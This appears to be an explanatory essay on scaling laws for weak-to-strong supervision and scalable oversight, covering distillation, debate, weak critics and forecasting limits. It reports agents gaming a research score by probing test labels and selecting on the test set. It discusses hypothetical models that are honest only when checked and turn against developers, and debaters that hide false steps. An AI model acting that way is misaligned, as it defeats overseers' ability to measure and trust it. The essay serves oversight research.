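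The position paper doesn't estimate how fast such skills decline. The law for on-policy distillation gives a rough idea of how much a decline could raise the student's error, if the law applied to people at all. If a human teacher's error rate rose from 20% to 25%, the student's error would rise by about 24%, which would cancel the benefit of doubling the student's size.

Mitchell and colleagues think design can counteract the loss. They want developers to build agents that support critical judgement, and employers to adopt working practices that maintain people's skills. If that worked, developers could improve the human teacher, as they can improve the teacher in experiments with models.

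Researchers could also use human supervisors in the experiment. Burns and colleagues suggest using labels from third-graders. They also mention "sandwiching", an existing proposal in which people less capable than the model at a task supervise it, and people more capable than the model grade the result. Sandwiching replaces a small model's errors with real human errors, but it is slower and more expensive than training on a small model's labels, and it works only where some people still outperform the model.

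### From small models to a production model

Most of the evidence comes from small models, so a developer would also have to hope that a method keeps working on a much larger one. In an automated research project by Wen and colleagues, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR of 0.97 on a small pair of Qwen models. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues also tried to repeat that success at scale.

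In three separate tasks, the student judged which of two chat replies was better, whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and one that differed from it. In coding, for example, the student trained on easy and medium problems, and the second test set contained harder ones.

The agents developed their methods on chat preferences. Wen and colleagues then applied two of these methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code.

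A similar weakness appeared when they moved to Claude Sonnet 4. They chose a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It has three steps:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies.
2. Estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, from signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees.
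3. Combine the two sources into corrected labels, train the student on them, and then repeat the estimate with the trained student's answers.

The method brought no clear gain on Anthropic's own preference data. In the first step, the larger model favoured one reply over the other so slightly that its answers could not correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked in the wrong way, since they allowed the model only a one-token choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have given a clearer preference.

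This result shows that a high PGR on a small pair is weak evidence that a large pair will also have one. It comes from a single method in a single setup, so it doesn't show that weak supervision fails on large models. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. They also expect methods that need a capable student to look useless on small models. For instance, reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in their experiments but might work on larger models.

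The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with weak supervision:

- They submitted sets of predictions that differed in a single answer and checked which scored better, which gave away the correct label. They did this for the five test questions they were least sure about.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test set, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation.
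- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. They also simply ran the programs.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. They used chat preferences for development because that dataset was the hardest to game. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the second test sets, which were meant to detect methods that don't generalise.

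Wen and colleagues conclude that agents can already do useful research on problems whose outcomes can be scored, and that the main difficulty is now designing good evaluations. They also argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let developers train models for problems that can't be scored. But developers would have to trust that the method transfers to those problems, and the result on Claude Sonnet 4 gives little reason for that trust so far.

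### Accuracy is not honesty

The laws for trained students predict loss on text or accuracy on problems with known answers. An overseer cannot tell from either whether a model is honest. Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model reporting what it believes, so an honest model can give a wrong answer when its belief is false, and a model can also give a right answer by accident.

A student that can recognise the flaw that every reviewer misses could report it, or it could call the program secure, the answer rewarded by training on the reviewers' labels. In an experiment with ground truth, calling the program secure would lower the student's accuracy, so researchers can use PGR to detect a student that only repeats its teacher's judgments.

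PGR can't detect a student that behaves differently where nobody can check. Such a model might answer truthfully when it expects that someone can verify the answer, and otherwise say what its raters want to hear. Every question in a weak-to-strong experiment has a known answer, so this model could recover the whole gap and produce a perfectly smooth scaling curve. Neither result would predict its behaviour on tasks people can't check.

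Researchers don't yet know whether weak supervision would produce such a student. It could, because training on a teacher's scores penalises only what the teacher marks down. But the students in the experiments described so far had no apparent reason to distinguish tasks that people can check from tasks they can't. The oversight contests did include deception, but the researchers had prompted the models to deceive, so the contests don't show whether training would lead to it.

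The agents in Wen and colleagues' project come closer. They were pursuing a score, found where it failed to measure the intended work, and exploited that. But they were not students of a weak teacher, and the researchers could still follow what they did. Wen and colleagues say the agents' ideas take far less time to understand and verify than they would have taken to invent. The researchers expect this to change if training rewards only outcomes, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

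Consistency checks offer a partial remedy, and Goel and colleagues recommend them for AI evaluators. If a model prefers reply A to reply B, it should still prefer A when the replies switch places. Testing this doesn't require knowing the correct answer. One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for confident preferences that survived the switch. The check can expose a confused model, but a model that always tells raters what they want to hear would pass it.

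### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman oversight

Researchers disagree about how serious these obstacles are. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Irving helped to develop debate as an oversight method and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky opened by suggesting that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

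Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as methods, so better results from pairs of models would not be enough to refute it. Even with a reliable scaling law, someone would have to notice when a new model fell outside the range where the law applies, and then withhold it.

Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky but is not convinced by the existing experiments. In an online comment, Irving calls later experiments on scalable oversight too underpowered to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a long chain of steps, at least one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, so the judge can't tell who is right. A method could work on short questions and fail in this way on long ones, and a law fitted to the short questions would not predict the failure.

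A small experiment could easily miss this problem. Engels and colleagues used a set of 20 questions. If a dishonest debater could build such an argument for one question in 20, a set of that size would contain no such question 36% of the time. Even if it contained one, a single wrong verdict would look like an ordinary mistake by the judge.

The same comment lists conditions that a theoretical analysis of debate has to impose, including that the first debater knows how to answer the claims correctly. This resembles the elicitation argument for weak supervision, which also depends on the stronger model already having the relevant knowledge. Irving hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants and more datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

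## What would a scaling law for student gains change in oversight research?

A reliable scaling law would show whether human supervision must improve as models grow, and by how much. The most optimistic suggestion so far comes from *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, in which small teachers improved much larger students and teachers larger than the student added little. Bao and colleagues infer that in on-policy distillation the supervisor's competence "need not grow" with the model it trains. If the pattern holds for the largest models, people could serve as a fixed weak teacher while their students keep improving.

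### If errors multiply and if they add

The suggestion depends on whether the two models' limits multiply or add. If they multiply, even a poor teacher is good enough for a large enough student, but if they add, the teacher sets a minimum error that a larger student can't reduce.

The table shows invented numbers for one fixed teacher. The first law is 40% × size^(−0.3). The second is 35% × size^(−0.385) + 5%, where the 5% comes from the teacher.

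| Student's size, relative to the smallest | Error if the limits multiply | Error if they add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 27.9% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| 30 | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.0% |

In the first four rows, the two laws differ by less than one percentage point. Bao and colleagues' fitted law covers about the same range of sizes with a typical error of 1.7 points, so an experiment like theirs could not tell the two laws apart. At 10,000 times the original size, the second student makes more than twice as many mistakes as the first.

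The multiplicative form fit their data slightly better than the additive form, and its advantage was larger for the contrast objective. When they left out each student size in turn, the multiplicative form's predictions were off by 0.9 points and the additive form's by 1.7. This is some evidence against a large error set by the teacher, but not against a small one.

### Trading teacher quality against student size

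If the multiplicative law is right, its exponents give an exchange rate:

- Halving the teacher's error multiplies the student's error by 0.5^0.95, or 0.52.
- Making the student ten times larger multiplies it by 10^(−0.30), or 0.50.

Either change roughly halves the student's error, and both together cut it to about a quarter. The first figure assumes the teacher improves without growing. Enlarging the teacher helps less. In a fit that uses only teacher and student size, a tenfold larger teacher (up to the student's own size) removes 29% of the student's error, while a tenfold larger student removes 47%. Most of the benefit of a larger student, though, is present before the teacher has any effect.

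Under an additive law, enlarging the student helps less and less compared with improving supervision. In the last row of the table, another tenfold increase in student size would lower the error only from 6.0% to 5.4%, while halving the teacher's part of the error would lower it to 3.5%. Eventually, almost all further improvement would have to come from better supervision.

The exchange rate also assumes that the tasks stay the same. But people give more capable models harder work, and a supervisor whose ability is fixed gets more of that work wrong. Suppose a student grows tenfold and moves on to tasks where its human teachers make twice as many mistakes. The growth multiplies the student's error by 0.50 and the extra mistakes multiply it by 1.93, so the two nearly cancel. If human mistakes triple, the student's error rises by about 40%. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore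 that the new tasks are harder for the student too. The law's optimistic reading therefore applies only to a fixed set of tasks.

### Better supervisors, better generalization or both

Jan Leike, who was co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team when it published the first weak-to-strong experiments, expected to need both. His 2023 post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* argues that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, and lists ways to combine them in case neither does. Three of them are:

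- People compare answers with the help of an AI assistant. The strongest available model learns from these comparisons and then serves as the reward model for training others.
- People judge debates between models, and a strong model learns to extend their judgments to new debates.
- Developers train their main model with assisted human supervision, and use a second model, trained by weak-to-strong methods on human labels, only to check it.

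The third option, using weak-to-strong generalization only to check a model trained in another way, addresses what Leike liked least about the technique. Using it on tasks that nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably recognize when its developers were taking one, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn against them. If the technique is only a check, developers don't have to rely on it alone.

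Leike's target for the combination was models with up to about four orders of magnitude more effective pretraining compute than a human-level model, which he described as a rough educated guess with large error bars. He guessed that simple weak-to-strong training might cover one of those orders of magnitude, and that another one or two might be covered because judging work is easier than producing it. Assisted supervision would have to cover the rest.

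A scaling law could replace such guesses with measurements, but it would also change what researchers measure. Leike treats each order of magnitude as extra distance that supervision has to cover. In the law fitted by Bao and colleagues, a larger student under the same teacher makes fewer mistakes, so the extra distance helps. The two views are compatible if the difficulty comes from harder tasks rather than model size. Researchers would then have to vary task difficulty as well as teacher and student size, which they didn't do when fitting the existing laws.

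The form of the law also affects where researchers should focus their effort. Suppose AI assistance halves human raters' mistakes and a new training method removes a quarter of the student's error. If errors multiply, together they leave 39% of the original error, and work on either side is always worthwhile. If errors add, a method that only helps the student learn faster doesn't reduce the teacher's part, so researchers would first have to find out which part is larger.

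### Weak critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) combines the two approaches by giving the supervisor an easier job. The weak model comments on the strong model's answer, for example by pointing out a missing condition, instead of labeling answers or choosing between them. The strong model then revises its answer. The comment can be vague as long as it isn't misleading.

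They first tried this without any training:

| Test | Strong model and critic | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 14B and 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 14B and 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8B and 1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The AIME gain is two problems out of 60, though the critic scored only 40% on its own. The IFEval gain is much larger, but the comparison doesn't include a strong model that revises its answer without a critique, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed.

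Another of their tests suggests that critique quality contributed little to the improvement on IFEval. Jin and colleagues picked out critiques that had led the strong model to spoil a correct answer, where there were any, and reused them on its other answers. With these harmful critiques, at least one of 16 attempts was right on 88.0% of problems, compared with 90.8% when each answer got its own critique and 77.8% without revision. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a good critique. Critique quality mattered more on the science questions, where the figures were 83.3% with harmful critiques, 90.4% with each answer's own critique and 83.8% without revision.

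To make the improvement permanent, they trained the strong model in repeated rounds:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model critiques each of them.
2. The strong model revises its answers.
3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
4. The strong model, with the critique in its prompt, acts as teacher for the same model without the critique. The student learns to write as if it had seen the critique.

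On IFEval, this raised the 14B model's average score from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, the score of a 4B model with a 1.7B critic rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth pass over the training data, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

The filter and the choice of when to stop both require correct answers. Without them, an overseer could still check whether a critique is relevant, but not whether it led to the right answer, and the science results show that bad critiques can cancel the benefit. Jin and colleagues didn't train a student on the same weak model's labels, so their results don't show that criticism is a better use of a weak supervisor than labeling. A scaling experiment could test this by training students of several sizes on each kind of signal and comparing how fast their errors fall.

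### Which parts of training still need people

A law about teachers and students covers only the part of training in which somebody evaluates the student's work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey methods that reduce the human share of the whole process. They distinguish the source of the reward from the source of the tasks and environments, and arrange the methods on a ladder with five levels:

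| Level | What people still provide during training | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, preference or judgment for every example | People cannot keep up with the volume or difficulty |
| L1 | Criteria, which a reward model or AI judge applies to many examples | The judge is biased, or the model exploits it |
| L2 | Tasks and environments, while rewards come from test results or the model's own confidence | The model reinforces its own mistakes or exploits gaps in the tests |
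| L3 | Broad goals, limits and a starting point, while the system generates tasks | Tasks are invalid, too easy or too much alike |
| L4 | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight | The parts of the system adapt to one another while real performance stalls |

Ordinary RLHF covers the first two levels because people compare answers and a reward model then applies their preferences. Yang and colleagues stress that the ladder classifies who does the work and doesn't measure how capable or well aligned a system is.

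Bao and colleagues present their fixed-teacher suggestion as a contribution to this program. Their law applies most directly to the lower levels, where the training signal is a weak supervisor's judgment. At higher levels, the training signal includes fewer human judgments, and people mostly set goals and audit results. No teacher-student law describes how well a fixed group of people can audit a system that writes its own tasks. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the feedback and the training tasks separately from the model's ability, because either may get worse unnoticed while the model's score rises.

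### Changes to research practice

Researchers looking for a scaling law would train a grid of teacher-student pairs, with narrow and wide gaps in strength, instead of reporting a single PGR. For each pair, they would report the teacher's score, the student's score before and after training, and the student's score when trained on correct answers. Readers could then see whether error keeps falling as the student gets stronger and the teacher stays the same, and how much of that fall comes from the stronger student's better starting point.

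With such a law, developers would also choose supervisors by how well their students do. According to the exponents Bao and colleagues fitted, a teacher twice as large has to make about 18% fewer mistakes to be equally useful, so the teacher with the best score may not be the best choice. The same approach could work for human supervisors. To compare two sets of rating instructions, a developer could train a small student on the labels people produce with each set, then test both students on questions that experts have checked. The instructions that work better for a small student may not work better for a large one, so the developer should try more than one size.

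Third, researchers would predict each result before training. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for ordinary benchmarks. It tests the smaller models in a family with hints of varying strength, fits a single formula to the results, and uses it to predict how the largest models will score without hints.

With weak supervision, a student scoring well below a scaling law's prediction could be a warning. Suppose a law that is usually accurate to within two percentage points predicts 77%, but the student scores 70%. The student may have copied more of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, lack the knowledge the task requires, or be holding back. This use of scaling laws is an inference that the teacher-student studies have not tested.

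Many of the alarms would have more ordinary causes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) mentions two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model whose losses differ by 40% because the developers had fixed inconsistencies in their code. The alarms would also work only on tasks with known answers.

### Small choices change long forecasts

All of this requires a law that extrapolates well, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Bao and colleagues cite *Scaling laws, carefully*, a June 2026 post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, on how small choices in fitting a curve can change its forecasts.

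Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how large the effect can be. They took four published sets of training results and fitted the usual formula, a sum of power laws with an error floor. They then searched for other versions that matched the data at least as well, and extended them all to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Better fitting reduces the differences but may not remove them. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of about 75.

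How a study defines model size can affect the scaling law it finds. Two influential studies disagreed about how fast a model should grow with training compute. One put the exponent at 0.73 and the other at 0.50, so with a hundred times more compute, the first recommends a model 29 times larger and the second a model ten times larger. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the gap to the first study's use of small models and its choice not to count the parameters that represent individual tokens.

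In ordinary training, such mistakes can cost little enough for a developer to absorb. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that a common fitting method is biased even on data without noise. Applied to the published data for Llama 3, Meta's language model, the bias would waste about $1.4 million of compute. A wrong forecast about supervision, however, could lead a developer to trust a poorly supervised model.

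Choshen and colleagues estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models and found that the best predictions of loss are typically off by about 4%. It is hard to expect greater accuracy, because retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. A single outlier model can also ruin a fit.

In one case, forecasts were much less accurate when the starting model was further in size from the one being predicted. Borrowing the effect of model size from another family to predict a model with 175 billion parameters gave an error of 15% when starting from a 30-billion-parameter model and 37% when starting from one with 8.7 billion.

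The best response is to make shorter forecasts. A developer could predict only the next model, refit the law once that model exists, and report the range of all formulas that fit about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm that computes this range for standard power laws. Short forecasts are enough for choosing supervisors or noticing a shortfall, but the claim that human supervision never has to improve requires the law to hold across many orders of magnitude.

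### Averages and rare failures

Even a perfect forecast of a model's average accuracy would not show how often it makes the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 99% of a model's tasks are routine, and its error on them falls from 20% to 2.5% as it grows a thousandfold. On the remaining 1%, where a mistake would be dangerous, its error falls only from 20% to 10%. The average error still falls to 2.6%, along almost the same curve as the error on routine tasks.

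Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describe this problem for language models in general. Averaging results over a whole test set gives clean trends but hides differences between the groups within it. They trained 255 models and tracked how the gaps between different test sets changed with scale. Oversight researchers could similarly fit a separate law to each kind of mistake they consider serious.

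That would work for kinds of failure that someone has thought of and that occur often enough to count. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer would need about 30,000 independent tests with no failures. A curve fitted to error rates of 10% or 20% can't replace those tests. Bao and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that distillation can pass on a teacher's biases and unsafe habits even while average accuracy rises, and that a good test score doesn't establish that the model is safe in other settings.

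### Better elicitation also makes models more capable

A method that gets more out of a strong model makes that model more useful, and possibly more dangerous, whether or not oversight of it improves. Bao and colleagues find their method practically appealing because a developer can train one small expert and pass its skill on to a whole family of models. A company could use a scaling law to do this more cheaply without ever applying the law to oversight.

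The added risk is probably modest on tasks with an automatic checker, because developers can already train on correct answers there. Weak supervision would add the most ability on tasks that nobody can check, which are also the tasks where overseers need it. The same technique might teach a model to report hidden flaws in a program or to write more persuasive text.

Developers could limit the side effect by using weak-to-strong training only for models that check other models, as in the third of Leike's combinations. This would direct more of the benefit to oversight, but the separation is hard to maintain because a model that evaluates difficult work well is also a good reward model, which a company could use to train a more capable agent.
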